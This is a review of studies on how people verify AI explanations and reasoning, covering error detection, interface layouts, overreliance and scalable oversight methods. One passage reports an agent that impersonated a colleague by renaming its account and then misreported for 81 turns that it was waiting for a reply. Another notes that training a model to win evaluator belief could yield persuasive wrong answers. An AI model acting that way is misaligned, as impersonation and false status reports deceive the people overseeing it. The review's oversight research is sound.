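In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared longer and shorter versions of a model's reasoning. They gave 125 high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that most of them could follow but not solve. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The rates below are calculated from the published acceptance rates.

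| Display | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 45.8% | 39.6% |
| Full reasoning trace | 46.0% | 25.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 49.0% | 34.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 42.0% | 26.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 53.1% | 32.3% |

People who saw the full reasoning trace caught as many wrong answers as people who saw only the answer, and rejected far fewer right ones. Their discernment (d′) was about 0.6, compared with 0.2 for the answer alone. They judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same share as people who saw arguments for and against, which is the display Palod and colleagues recommend. For the full trace, these figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that reasoning traces persuade people without informing them.

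All these comparisons are uncertain. With 25 people per arm, each checking four wrong answers, the study could reliably detect only differences in catch rate of about 20 points or more. The drop in false alarms with the full trace would have a p-value of about 0.03 if every judgement were independent. The differences between the trace and its summary could easily be due to chance. A different model wrote the summary, so the two differed in more than length.

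People seem to have treated the quality of the trace as evidence about the answer. They accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they didn't. Yet their judgments were right only 56% of the time when they found the trace helpful, compared with 67% when they didn't. Palod and colleagues cite research showing that whether a trace is correct is only loosely related to whether its answer is. An overseer who checks every step may therefore reject a right answer because of a faulty step that did not affect it.

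### Which flaws people notice in a chain

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted flaws in a model's reasoning to see which ones people notice. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a short text about a moral situation, the model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and its reasoning. The researchers first checked the reasoning chains for errors, then edited most of them. Omissions removed a premise or a step in the argument, contradictions made one part of the chain conflict with another, and hallucinations added a detail found in neither the picture nor the text.

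Participants judged whether each reasoning chain contained a factual or logical error. They reported an error in 69.0% of the chains with contradictions and 66.3% of those with hallucinations, but only 39.4% of those with omissions and 15.5% of the clean chains. Sensitivity (d′) was about 0.75 for omissions and about 1.5 for the other two flaws.

Readers can catch a contradiction by comparing two statements and an invented detail by checking it against the picture, but an omission leaves them nothing to check. They may also fill in the missing premise without asking whether it is true. In the tile example, "each tile is half a foot, so 200 tiles cover 100 square feet" reads smoothly because the false step about area is missing. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have thought an omitted step too obvious to mention, in which case failing to report it was not really a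 mistake.

People gave a single yes or no answer about the whole chain, so someone could have answered yes because of a sentence that was sound, as people evidently did with some clean chains. The detection rates therefore don't show how many people could have pointed to the planted flaw. They also don't measure how often people caught wrong verdicts, because half of the verdicts matched the dataset's label.

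Omissions may also be the most common flaw in practice. When GPT-5.2 examined reasoning from six models that handle images and text, it found omissions more often than contradictions or hallucinations. But that count is rough. In a separate test, model judges found between 31% and 79% of planted omissions across two differently worded prompts.

Participants' trust in the model correlated strongly with their agreement with its verdict (r = 0.82). Among people who saw a flawed chain, those who reported an error rated their trust in the model at 1.99 out of 7 on average, while those who missed it gave 3.12, close to the 3.23 for clean chains. These results could mean that people who agree with a verdict read the reasoning less carefully, or that people who spot a flaw then come to disagree with the verdict. Park and colleagues say their data do not show that agreement reduces attention.

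The researchers also varied how certain the reasoning sounded. People reported errors in 50.4% of chains with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording, but their trust barely changed. These figures average about 46%, well below the 58% average for flawed chains, so they apparently include clean chains too. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report any error, without making them worse at telling flawed chains from clean ones.

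Expressed certainty did affect trust in a smaller study, *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which gave 68 people a fact-checking task with written rationales from a language model. Correct rationales and expressions of certainty increased trust, confidence and adoption of the model's advice, while expressions of uncertainty reduced all three. Showing the rationale immediately, after a delay or on request made no significant difference. These formats changed when people saw the rationale but not how finely it divided the reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about granularity.

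### Layouts that help people locate the faulty step

The best evidence on locating errors comes from *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). The study analysed results from 125 students, who each checked ten solutions to school mathematics problems. Nine of the ten contained an error, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step or a faulty unit conversion. Students who judged a solution incorrect also had to name the faulty step.

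One group read the steps as plain text. The other three used interactive versions of the same reasoning, shown as highlighted text, lines of simple code or a graph with linked boxes.

| Layout | Correct verdicts | Faulty step located | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
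| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

People did significantly better with each interactive layout than with plain text, on verdicts and on locating the mistake. Time did not differ significantly between individual layouts. The paper reports the same overall test result for verdicts, location and time, which is almost certainly a reporting error, so the comparisons between pairs of layouts are a better guide.

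The verdict scores are hard to interpret because a student who rejected all ten solutions would have scored 90%, higher than any group did. The location scores are more convincing, since a student who rejected everything would still have had to find the wrong step among four to seven steps.

All four layouts divided the reasoning into steps, so the gain can't come from using a smaller unit. The interactive versions also added a summary of the problem and gave each quantity its own colour throughout. The three interactive layouts did not differ significantly in their verdict scores, so these shared features may account for much of the benefit. The problems were easy for undergraduates, who could work out each step themselves. An overseer who doesn't know that a half-foot tile covers a quarter of a square foot could read the faulty box and still accept it.

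Real reasoning can be far longer. *When the Chain Breaks* describes traces of more than 100 steps, where giving every simple operation its own box clutters the display and adds little meaning. Its participants found it easier to locate a suspicious step than to explain what was wrong with it, especially when the error was one of logic. Some errors also spread over several steps. In one trace about baseball statistics, the model first marked a figure as uncertain and later treated it as established, so a reader who checked only the later step would have missed the warning.

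### Following a model through a longer task

Steps can also be separate tasks. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025), 233 people checked claims with an AI system that used GPT-3.5 to split each claim into three smaller ones. One claim, for example, said that a group of emigrants took no slaves with them and also described their route. Some participants judged the whole claim before seeing the AI's verdict, and others first judged each part using documents from Wikipedia.

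Judging the parts helped people when the AI's verdict was wrong, but it did not improve accuracy overall. He and colleagues warn that it can also lead people to reject good advice if they don't think carefully about each part. When participants also had to rate the usefulness of every document, they performed worse, possibly because of the extra mental effort. The conditions favoured catching errors, since each of the three wrong verdicts depended on at least one wrong answer about a part. Participants also had to do the steps themselves, which is more demanding than reading them.

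In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a display of an AI agent's finished work. Twenty people judged whether the agent had completed office tasks successfully. They saw either a chat window with the result and a list of progress steps, or the same window plus a graph of everything the agent had done, in which they could open each step to see its inputs and outputs. Every task contained an error, so the study could measure how often people caught errors but not how often they rejected correct work.

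| What went wrong | Chat only | With graph |
|---|---|---|
| The agent treated a fictional place in a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The prompt swapped the destinations of two groups of articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The prompt left out one of three required lists | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent added old reviews along with the new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| All tasks | 7 of 23 (30%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

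The overall difference was significant. The graph helped most when the error changed the structure of the work. One participant saw that the graph had branches for two lists and realised that a third was missing. An omission is easier to see in a graph than in prose, but only if the overseer knows what should be there. These participants had a description of the task to compare with the graph. The graph helped less with the fictional place, because spotting that error required knowledge about one word in a CV.

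People with the graph also did better when they checked more than the graph. Both judgements were wrong in the two sessions where someone checked only the graph, while 11 of 13 were right in the sessions where people also inspected the output and compared the sources of information. More careful participants may have chosen to cross-check, so these numbers don't prove that cross-checking caused the success.

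### Correcting the error

Few of these experiments asked people to correct the mistakes they found. Yes-or-no questions can't test correction, and Zhou's students only had to name the faulty step. Wu and colleagues asked participants to adapt the agent's work to a related task, which is different from repairing a mistake in it. Participants succeeded in 17 of 23 attempts when they edited the graph and 13 of 23 when they wrote a new prompt, but the difference was not significant.

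*XAgen* (2025) comes closer to testing whether people can fix errors. Participants had to find failures in the work of several cooperating AI agents and revise the files that controlled them. They reported that a flowchart made the workflow easier to understand, and some valued an automatic judge that identified which agent had caused an error. But the 20-minute sessions were too short for participants to finish improving the workflow. Noticing an error also may not be enough to fix it, as with the guessed ticket price in the aquarium task.

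## When does an explanation lead people to check rather than trust?

People are more likely to check an answer when the explanation makes checking much easier than solving the problem themselves. The clearest evidence comes from maze tasks in which every wrong answer came with a visible fault. Some other researchers argue that explanations help only if they let people verify the answer. Others argue that too much detail hides errors, or that any explanation makes an answer more persuasive. Each account implies a different best size for the units of an explanation, and most of these implications haven't been tested.

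### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by being right. In a simple version of this idea, someone believes that an answer has a probability q of being wrong and would gain B by correcting it. If checking always leads to the right answer, it is worth doing when it costs less than

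q × B

If a model is wrong 20% of the time and a right answer pays 50 cents, checking is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If a right answer pays only 1 cent, checking is worth up to a fifth of a cent. If the model is wrong only 2% of the time, checking even a 50-cent answer is worth at most 1 cent of effort, so explanations need to become easier to check as models improve.

The researchers tested their account in five experiments with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI chose the right one 80% of the time. The explanation highlighted the AI's path through the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

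On small and medium mazes (10 × 10 and 25 × 25 squares), people accepted wrong exits about as often with the highlighted path as without it. On large mazes (50 × 50), the path made them accept wrong exits less often. That fits the account, because a small maze is quick to solve without the path, while in a large one following the path is far easier than searching for the exit.

In another experiment, people saw the same path written as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". They did no better than people with no explanation, and on the two larger maze sizes they accepted more wrong exits than people who saw the highlighted path. The list divides the path into the smallest possible steps, but a reader has to match each step to the maze to notice that the path goes through a wall. Finer steps therefore don't necessarily make an explanation easier to check.

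As expected, people also accepted fewer wrong exits when they were paid more. In this experiment, 114 people solved large mazes for 1 cent each and for 50 cents each, in varying order. In the last experiment, 76 people chose between a maze with only the AI's suggestion, for 100 credits, and one with an explanation, for fewer credits. They gave up about 17 more credits for the highlighted path on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for the highlighted path than for the written directions.

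In one small exploratory arm, the highlighted path through the maze turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit. But a system could draw that blue line only if it could already detect that its answer was wrong. Even the ordinary highlighted path was unusually helpful, because anyone who followed it would always find the error. Highlights on influential words don't give people such a test, and Vasconcelos and colleagues leave open whether their account applies to that kind of explanation.

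### Explanations that settle the question

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. It compares two examples of highlighted text. In the first, the answer is that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, and the highlighted passage gives his birthplace, so a reader can verify the answer if the source is reliable. In the second, a model has wrongly labelled a film review as positive. The highlights mark praise for the special effects, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible, so the highlights don't let a reader verify the label. Both explanations are highlighted text, so the form of an explanation doesn't determine whether it helps.

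The maze path resembles what computer scientists call a certificate, a proposed solution that is quick to check even if it was slow to find. A valid path proves that the exit is reachable, but a path that goes through a wall leaves open whether another route exists. Someone who spots a bad explanation may therefore still have to solve the problem from scratch.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 combinations of study and task by whether the explanation allowed verification. In all five where it did, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three, they did, but they performed just as well without explanations. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known. They also counted only cases where people with the AI outperformed both, which is a much harder test than catching more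 errors than a label-only group.

Explanations can improve people's decisions without settling whether people check the model or trust it. Guo and colleagues re-analysed an experiment on detecting deceptive texts and found that all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. In Bansal and colleagues' review-classification experiment, however, the explanations contained little information that people's own judgements didn't already reflect, so they could do little to improve decisions.

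In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), non-experts identified defective electronic products more precisely with explanations than with the AI's output alone. They took about the same time per image either way (4.50 and 4.61 seconds). This result is compatible with people verifying the AI's output, since they can often confirm a visible defect once they know where to look.

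The effort and verifiability accounts agree about mazes but differ on whether more motivation would help. Higher pay should help if people skip checks because the effort isn't worthwhile, but it can't make an explanation useful if nothing in it bears on whether the answer is right.

### Detail that hides errors

An explanation can also distract people from what they are judging. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its prediction. The formula appeared to use either two or eight facts about each apartment, but both versions gave the same prediction for almost every apartment.

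The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with prices scaled down to the US median, found the same result. The researchers had expected the opposite, because anyone who reads the formula can see how much it adds for a bathroom.

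The researchers suspect that the extra information stopped people from noticing the odd apartment. In a fourth experiment, they told people in a message that the apartment was unusual, and the harm from showing the formula disappeared. This supports their explanation, although they didn't measure where people looked.

The evidence that more detail does more harm is weaker. People found the eight-factor formula much harder to understand. Their guesses at the model's predictions were off by $261,000 on average, compared with $132,000 for the two-factor formula. But the number of factors had no strong effect on how well they corrected the model's mistakes, and it mattered less than whether they saw the formula at all.

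*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) tested longer explanations more directly by asking people whether an output was consistent with an input and an explanation. When explanations were more complex, people took longer to check and were less satisfied. If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, the extra time gives them a reason to skip the check.

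### Does any explanation make an answer more convincing?

According to the persuasion account, people are more likely to accept a model's answer when it comes with an explanation, whatever the explanation's quality. Fok and Weld cite several studies that found this. If this is generally true, a bad explanation should raise agreement with the model about as much as a good one.

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, tested both predictions with 1,058 people who guessed ages from photographs. In three arms, people saw the same model's age estimates with different heatmaps. One set of heatmaps came from that model, another from a model that had learned to use the background, and a third was random and avoided the face.

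| What people saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| No AI | 10.0 |
| Prediction only | 8.4 |
| Prediction with the model's own heatmap | 8.0 |
| Prediction with a heatmap from the faulty model | 8.5 |
| Prediction with a random heatmap | 8.7 |

The faulty heatmaps did not significantly reduce trust, which the researchers measured by how close people's guesses were to the model's. People rated even the random heatmaps 4.7 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, compared with 5.4 for the genuine ones. One participant said the AI was poor at recognising faces but went along with it because the ages sounded mostly right.

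This supports the persuasion account less than it appears to, because none of the heatmaps significantly raised trust above the prediction-only arm either. People seem to have judged the predictions and largely ignored the heatmaps. The confidence intervals don't rule out moderate effects, though. Genuine heatmaps could have brought guesses about 1.1 years closer to the model, and random ones could have pushed them about 1.5 years further away.

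Other results also count against the idea that the mere presence of an explanation persuades people. The written maze directions didn't increase overreliance, and *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?* (Lim, 2023) found that explanations had limited effects on 180 people's agreement with an automated fact-checker. The quality of an explanation can matter too. *Imperfections of XAI* (2025), a study of 136 people, found that incorrect explanations changed how much people relied on the AI. The idea fits fluent prose better than heatmaps, since written justifications led people to accept more answers, both right and wrong, in the factual-question study by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues.

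### Forty claims and ten checks

Error flags on a long answer affect which parts people check. In a hypothetical example, an answer contains 40 claims, four of them wrong, and a reviewer has time to check ten. Each check shows for certain whether a claim is wrong.

| What the reviewer checks | Errors caught on average | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Ten claims at random | 10 × 4/40 = 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Ten of twelve flagged claims, three of which are wrong | 10 × 3/12 = 2.5 | 1.5 |
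| Ten flagged claims, one of which is wrong | 10 × 1/10 = 1.0 | 3.0 |

The twelve flags more than double the number of errors caught, but the reviewer never looks at the fourth error. The ten poor flags do no better than chance, and a reviewer who works through them may wrongly believe that the system has vetted everything else. A reviewer who finds one error in ten random claims can estimate that about three remain in the other 30.

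That belief is a form of automation bias. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) defines this bias as favouring an automated aid while ignoring information that contradicts it. It leads to errors of commission, where people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the aid didn't flag. In the code-highlighting study, programmers who assumed that unmarked code was correct risked errors of omission.

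Language models show a similar weakness when they use another tool's output. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave models code to inspect for security flaws, along with notes from an analysis program. A false note that the code contained a necessary safeguard lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. A false warning that a safeguard was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, and often the model looked for the safeguard and found it. The study had no human reviewers, so it is only a parallel, but it suggests that false reassurance can be more dangerous than a false alarm. Many readers take an unflagged claim as a kind of reassurance.

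The same arithmetic shows why it matters how many claims each flag covers. Suppose the 40 claims are split into ten paragraphs of four, and the four errors are in different paragraphs. A system that flags exactly those paragraphs marks 16 claims, so ten checks catch 10 × 4/16 = 2.5 errors on average. If the system flags only the four wrong claims, the reviewer catches them all with four checks. A single flag on the whole answer doesn't narrow the search, so ten checks catch one error on average. Reviewers therefore catch more errors with smaller flags, provided that flags are equally accurate at every level and each claim takes the same effort to check.

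Larger flags work better when the system can find the right paragraph but not the right claim. A flag on the whole paragraph still covers the error when a claim-level flag would land on the sentence next to it. Larger flags also work better if the reviewer can check several claims together against one source. If checking a whole paragraph takes only as long as checking 2.5 claims separately, the reviewer can check all four flagged paragraphs and catch every error.

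Flagging single words may not save any checks, because the reviewer still has to verify the claim containing the flagged word. The most useful flag therefore marks the smallest unit that a person can check on its own, provided the system is accurate at that level.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing designs require people to think before they can accept a system's answer, for example by making them wait or commit to their own answer first. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, such designs reduced overreliance in an earlier experiment but also made people follow correct advice less often. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

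Kokje and colleagues found the same trade-off in three experiments where people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs. In one experiment, people who decided first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs followed its advice less often than people who saw the advice from the start. They were also more confident when they rejected wrong advice, but not when they accepted correct advice.

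When people could request similarity scores, they also followed the AI less than when the scores appeared automatically. But when they could request a "match" or "mismatch" result, those who asked for it followed the AI more. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly in any of the three experiments, so the delays seem mostly to have changed how willing people were to accept the AI's advice.

Deciding before seeing the model's prediction didn't help in the age-guessing study either. People who decided first had an average error of 8.5 years, compared with 8.4 for those who saw the prediction immediately. In Yao's fake-news experiment, many people who decided first still abandoned a right answer. But when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate every apartment price before seeing the model, showing its formula no longer did detectable harm.

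Leaving out part of an explanation can also make people do some of the reasoning themselves. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. They saw a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions in both tasks. A complete explanation may therefore be the wrong goal, but the study varied how much of an explanation people saw, not the size of its units.

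### The average effect

Across many studies, explanations improve people's performance only slightly beyond what an AI's prediction achieves alone. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in which people chose between fixed options, and measured effects in standard deviations of performance.

| Comparison | Pooled effect | 95% interval |
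|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

An effect of 0.09 means the average person with explanations does better than about 54% of people who see only the AI's output. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for explanations by example, and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which show what change to the input would alter the prediction. These differences were not significant (p = 0.49). Haag did not compare word-level explanations with phrase-level or sentence-level ones.

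Feedback may matter more than the type of explanation. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-analysed 370 results from 74 studies that compared people working with an AI against the better of the two alone. When people saw explanations but got no feedback on the right answers, the combination did worse than the better partner by 0.31 standard deviations (95% interval 0.11 to 0.48). With both explanations and feedback, it did better by 0.30, but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

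The negative figure comes from a comparison with the better partner, not with the same AI without explanations, so it doesn't mean that explanations made people worse. Only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback in any condition, and none assigned it at random. The link with feedback is still plausible, because people need to learn what a bad explanation looks like. The maze participants had practised with feedback before their test.

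Neither meta-analysis reports catch rates separately.

### What the accounts imply about unit size

| Account | Prediction | Closest test so far |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking | The best unit is the cheapest to check, and the choice matters most on hard or long tasks | Highlighted paths against written directions in mazes |
| Verifiability | Size matters only if it changes whether people can verify the answer | Evidence sentences against longer passages |
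| Load | People miss more errors as the display gets fuller | Formulas with two or eight factors |
| Persuasion | Explanations of any size raise acceptance of right and wrong answers alike | Explanations against none, with mixed results |

None of these tests kept the information the same and changed only how it was divided into units. To test the effort account, researchers would also need to vary the length or difficulty of the task, since a difference between words and sentences might appear only when reading everything takes considerable effort. To test the persuasion account, they would need both right and wrong answers at each unit size, to see whether unit size changes how well people tell them apart or only how readily people accept answers.

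Fok and Weld propose an experiment in which two of the accounts conflict. A maze has three exits, and the AI says which is nearest. They predict that showing only the path to that exit won't help, because people can't tell whether another route is shorter. They expect that showing the shortest path to each exit will help. But if extra detail hides errors, the two additional paths could make a mistake harder to spot.

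## What do these results imply for scalable oversight?

Scalable oversight methods mostly give people material for checking an answer rather than an account of how the model produced it. This makes them more like the evidence sentences and error flags that helped people in some earlier experiments than like word heatmaps. But in two experiments, simple versions of these methods did not make people more accurate overall. Programmers overseeing a coding agent also missed most of its hidden errors while feeling confident.

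### What the reviewer reads

Suppose a model reads a 60-page lease and concludes that the tenant can leave after a year. The table shows invented examples of what a reviewer might see under four methods.

| Method | Unit the reviewer reads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | A fault that a second model claims to have found | The answer ignores clause 14, which requires six months' notice. |
| Task splitting | A smaller question with its own answer | How much notice must the tenant give? Six months. |
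| Debate | Arguments for two competing answers | One model cites clause 9 to show that the tenant can leave. Another cites clause 14 to show that they can't. |
| Cited answer | One claim and the passage that supports it | The tenant can leave after a year (clause 9). |

A critique or a citation narrows the search for errors to one place. Task splitting reduces how much a reviewer has to understand at once, but someone still has to decide whether the parts combine into a correct answer. In a debate, the opposing model has to find the weak point in the argument.

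The classifier studies mostly used short texts that people could read in full. An AI agent's work can run to hundreds of steps, and an error may do no visible harm until much later. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A reviewer who read only those reports would see nothing wrong.

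In 95 failed runs of such systems, half of the original errors occurred in the first 18% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Human labellers had often marked a later step as the decisive mistake, though they were answering a slightly different question. The researchers used an AI model, Claude, to trace the errors, which makes these figures less certain.

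Reviewers may also know less than the model, and the model may have learned to persuade them. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) discuss open consultancy, in which a model chooses an answer and argues for it. One proposed version also trains the model by rewarding it when an evaluator believes the answer, which could produce convincing arguments for wrong answers. They used open consultancy without that training, so their participants probably had an easier task than people overseeing a model that had learned to persuade.

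### Two experiments on confirmation bias

In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. People gave their own answer first, then questioned GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, before giving a final one. The model's initial answers, recorded beforehand, were right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Half of the participants also read an argument from the model for each of the two answers before the conversation.

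The second experiment gave people internet access and far more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of smaller questions, written by GPT-4, that they could look up to test its answer. For example, one question was which of two Lojban sentences correctly translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the list included looking up the exact meaning of the verb in each.

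| Experiment and group | Final accuracy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First: conversation only | 69% | 75% |
| First: conversation and arguments for both answers | 73% | 75% |
| Second: answer and online research | 74% | 75% |
| Second: the same, with a list of smaller questions | 73% | 75% |

No group beat the model, so participants would have done at least as well by copying its answers. In the first experiment, participants ended up right on 72 of the 192 questions where the model's initial answer was wrong, a catch rate of 37.5%. The published averages imply that they also rejected about 18% of its right answers, or roughly 100.

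Even that catch rate overstates how well people found errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, GPT-3.5 switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 12 others, people appeared to have entered the wrong answer by mistake, already knew the answer, broke the rules by looking it up, or learned nothing useful. That leaves 40 cases, or 21% of the wrong answers, in which people drew contradictions out of the model or pieced together the right answer from its replies. As Recchia and colleagues point out, looking for contradictions won't work on a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

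Arguments for both answers made people significantly more accurate when the model's initial answer was wrong (p < 0.001). If the two groups did equally well on the other questions, the four-point difference in overall accuracy implies that the arguments helped people catch about 16 more errors per hundred. This analysis was exploratory, and the arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy. They also made people move less towards the model's answer in general, so some of the benefit may come from greater caution. Arguments for and against an answer also produced the highest catch rate in the study by Palod and colleagues, though possibly by chance.

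In the second experiment, the list of smaller questions did not significantly change people's accuracy, either overall (p = 0.19) or when GPT-4 was wrong. People with the list moved as far towards GPT-4's wrong answers as people without it, but less far towards its right ones. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions on the lists would help a non-expert find the right answer, so better lists might do better. Splitting did help people resist wrong verdicts in the claim-checking study by He and colleagues, where at least one part always exposed the mistake.

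People in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, since people knew that the model was usually right. A wrong answer usually contains many true claims, and confirming each one can make the conclusion seem more likely to be right. This is a risk for any method that divides an answer into small units, because a reviewer may check five correct parts and never get to the wrong one.

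The questions themselves could also explain the rise in confidence, because difficult questions may lead people to the wrong answer even if they haven't seen the model's. Ten other people answered the questions using only online research and scored 73%, about the same as those who saw GPT-4's answers. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment. But the group was small and not randomly assigned, so the comparison can't show whether seeing GPT-4's answers lowered scores in the main experiment.

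Recchia and colleagues also reconsidered a more hopeful experiment from 2022, in which people working with a language model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, those who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This suggests people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, so it will become less useful as models improve.

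### Critiques and false alarms

Self-critique, where a model looks for faults in its own output, dates from 2022. Later researchers trained separate critics. According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained models to critique model-written code, and these critics caught more bugs than unaided people. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critique to a human one in 63% of cases. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with a critic reported fewer of these than the critic alone.

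The reduction in imaginary bugs matters more for oversight than the raters' preference does, because false reports are a much bigger problem when real errors are rare. Suppose a critic reports a fault in 80% of faulty functions and 10% of correct ones.

| Per 1,000 functions | Test set, half faulty | Real code, 2% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty functions | 500 | 20 |
| Real faults reported | 400 | 16 |
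| False reports | 50 | 98 |
| Share of reports that are real | 89% | 14% |

The same critic looks reliable on the test set but is wrong in about six of seven reports on the real code. A reviewer who gets used to dismissing its complaints may dismiss the valid ones too. A critique usually points to something small and easy to find, so the reviewer mainly has to decide whether the complaint is true.

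Researchers have more recently tried to improve the reviews themselves. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* cites a 2025 experiment on 1,000 verified code changes, in which combining several AI reviews raised F1 by up to 44%. F1 is a score that rises when reviews find more real faults and falls when they report more false ones. It doesn't measure how many bugs people would catch by reading the reviews.

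### Confident programmers, hidden defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people who used an AI coding agent to complete six short Python tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the tests missed. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality.

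Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). They didn't miss the rest simply because they skipped the checking. The table shows how far they got with the 71 defects.

| Stage reached | Number of defects |
|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
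| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check. The largest loss came between the first two stages, when participants reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own work without saying what to look for. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero, but testing a cancelled charge would not. Participants usually understood such evidence once they had produced it.

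People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 when they caught the defect and 3.5 when they missed it. They also spent almost twice as long on the tasks where they caught it (10.8 minutes versus 5.8).

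Programming skill seemed to matter too. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

The proportion of defects fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions performed. Practice may explain part of that rise. A visible failure may also make people more alert for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failed tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The latter result comes from only six people.

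The share of participants who fixed a defect ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the defect, so the overall catch rate depends heavily on the choice of tasks. The experiment also did not compare different explanations, so it shows where checking failed but not which display would have prevented the failure.

Many programmers don't want to review constantly. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), a system for adjusting how independently coding agents work, 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review, but 11 preferred to check in only at key milestones. If errors in coding tasks begin as early as those Wang, Wen and colleagues traced, a check at an early milestone may be more useful than one at the final milestone.

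### How much text should a citation cover?

A citation seems easiest to check when it points to a single sentence. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined how requiring models to cite single sentences affects their citations. The researchers divided long documents into numbered blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. Four open-weight language models answered questions and cited the blocks that supported each statement. The models always saw the whole document, and the researchers compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text.

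In one example, a sentence names Alberic III, and a later one gives the relationship the question asks about. The model answered correctly but cited only the sentence with the name, which did not support its answer. When the sentences formed a single block, the citation included all the evidence.

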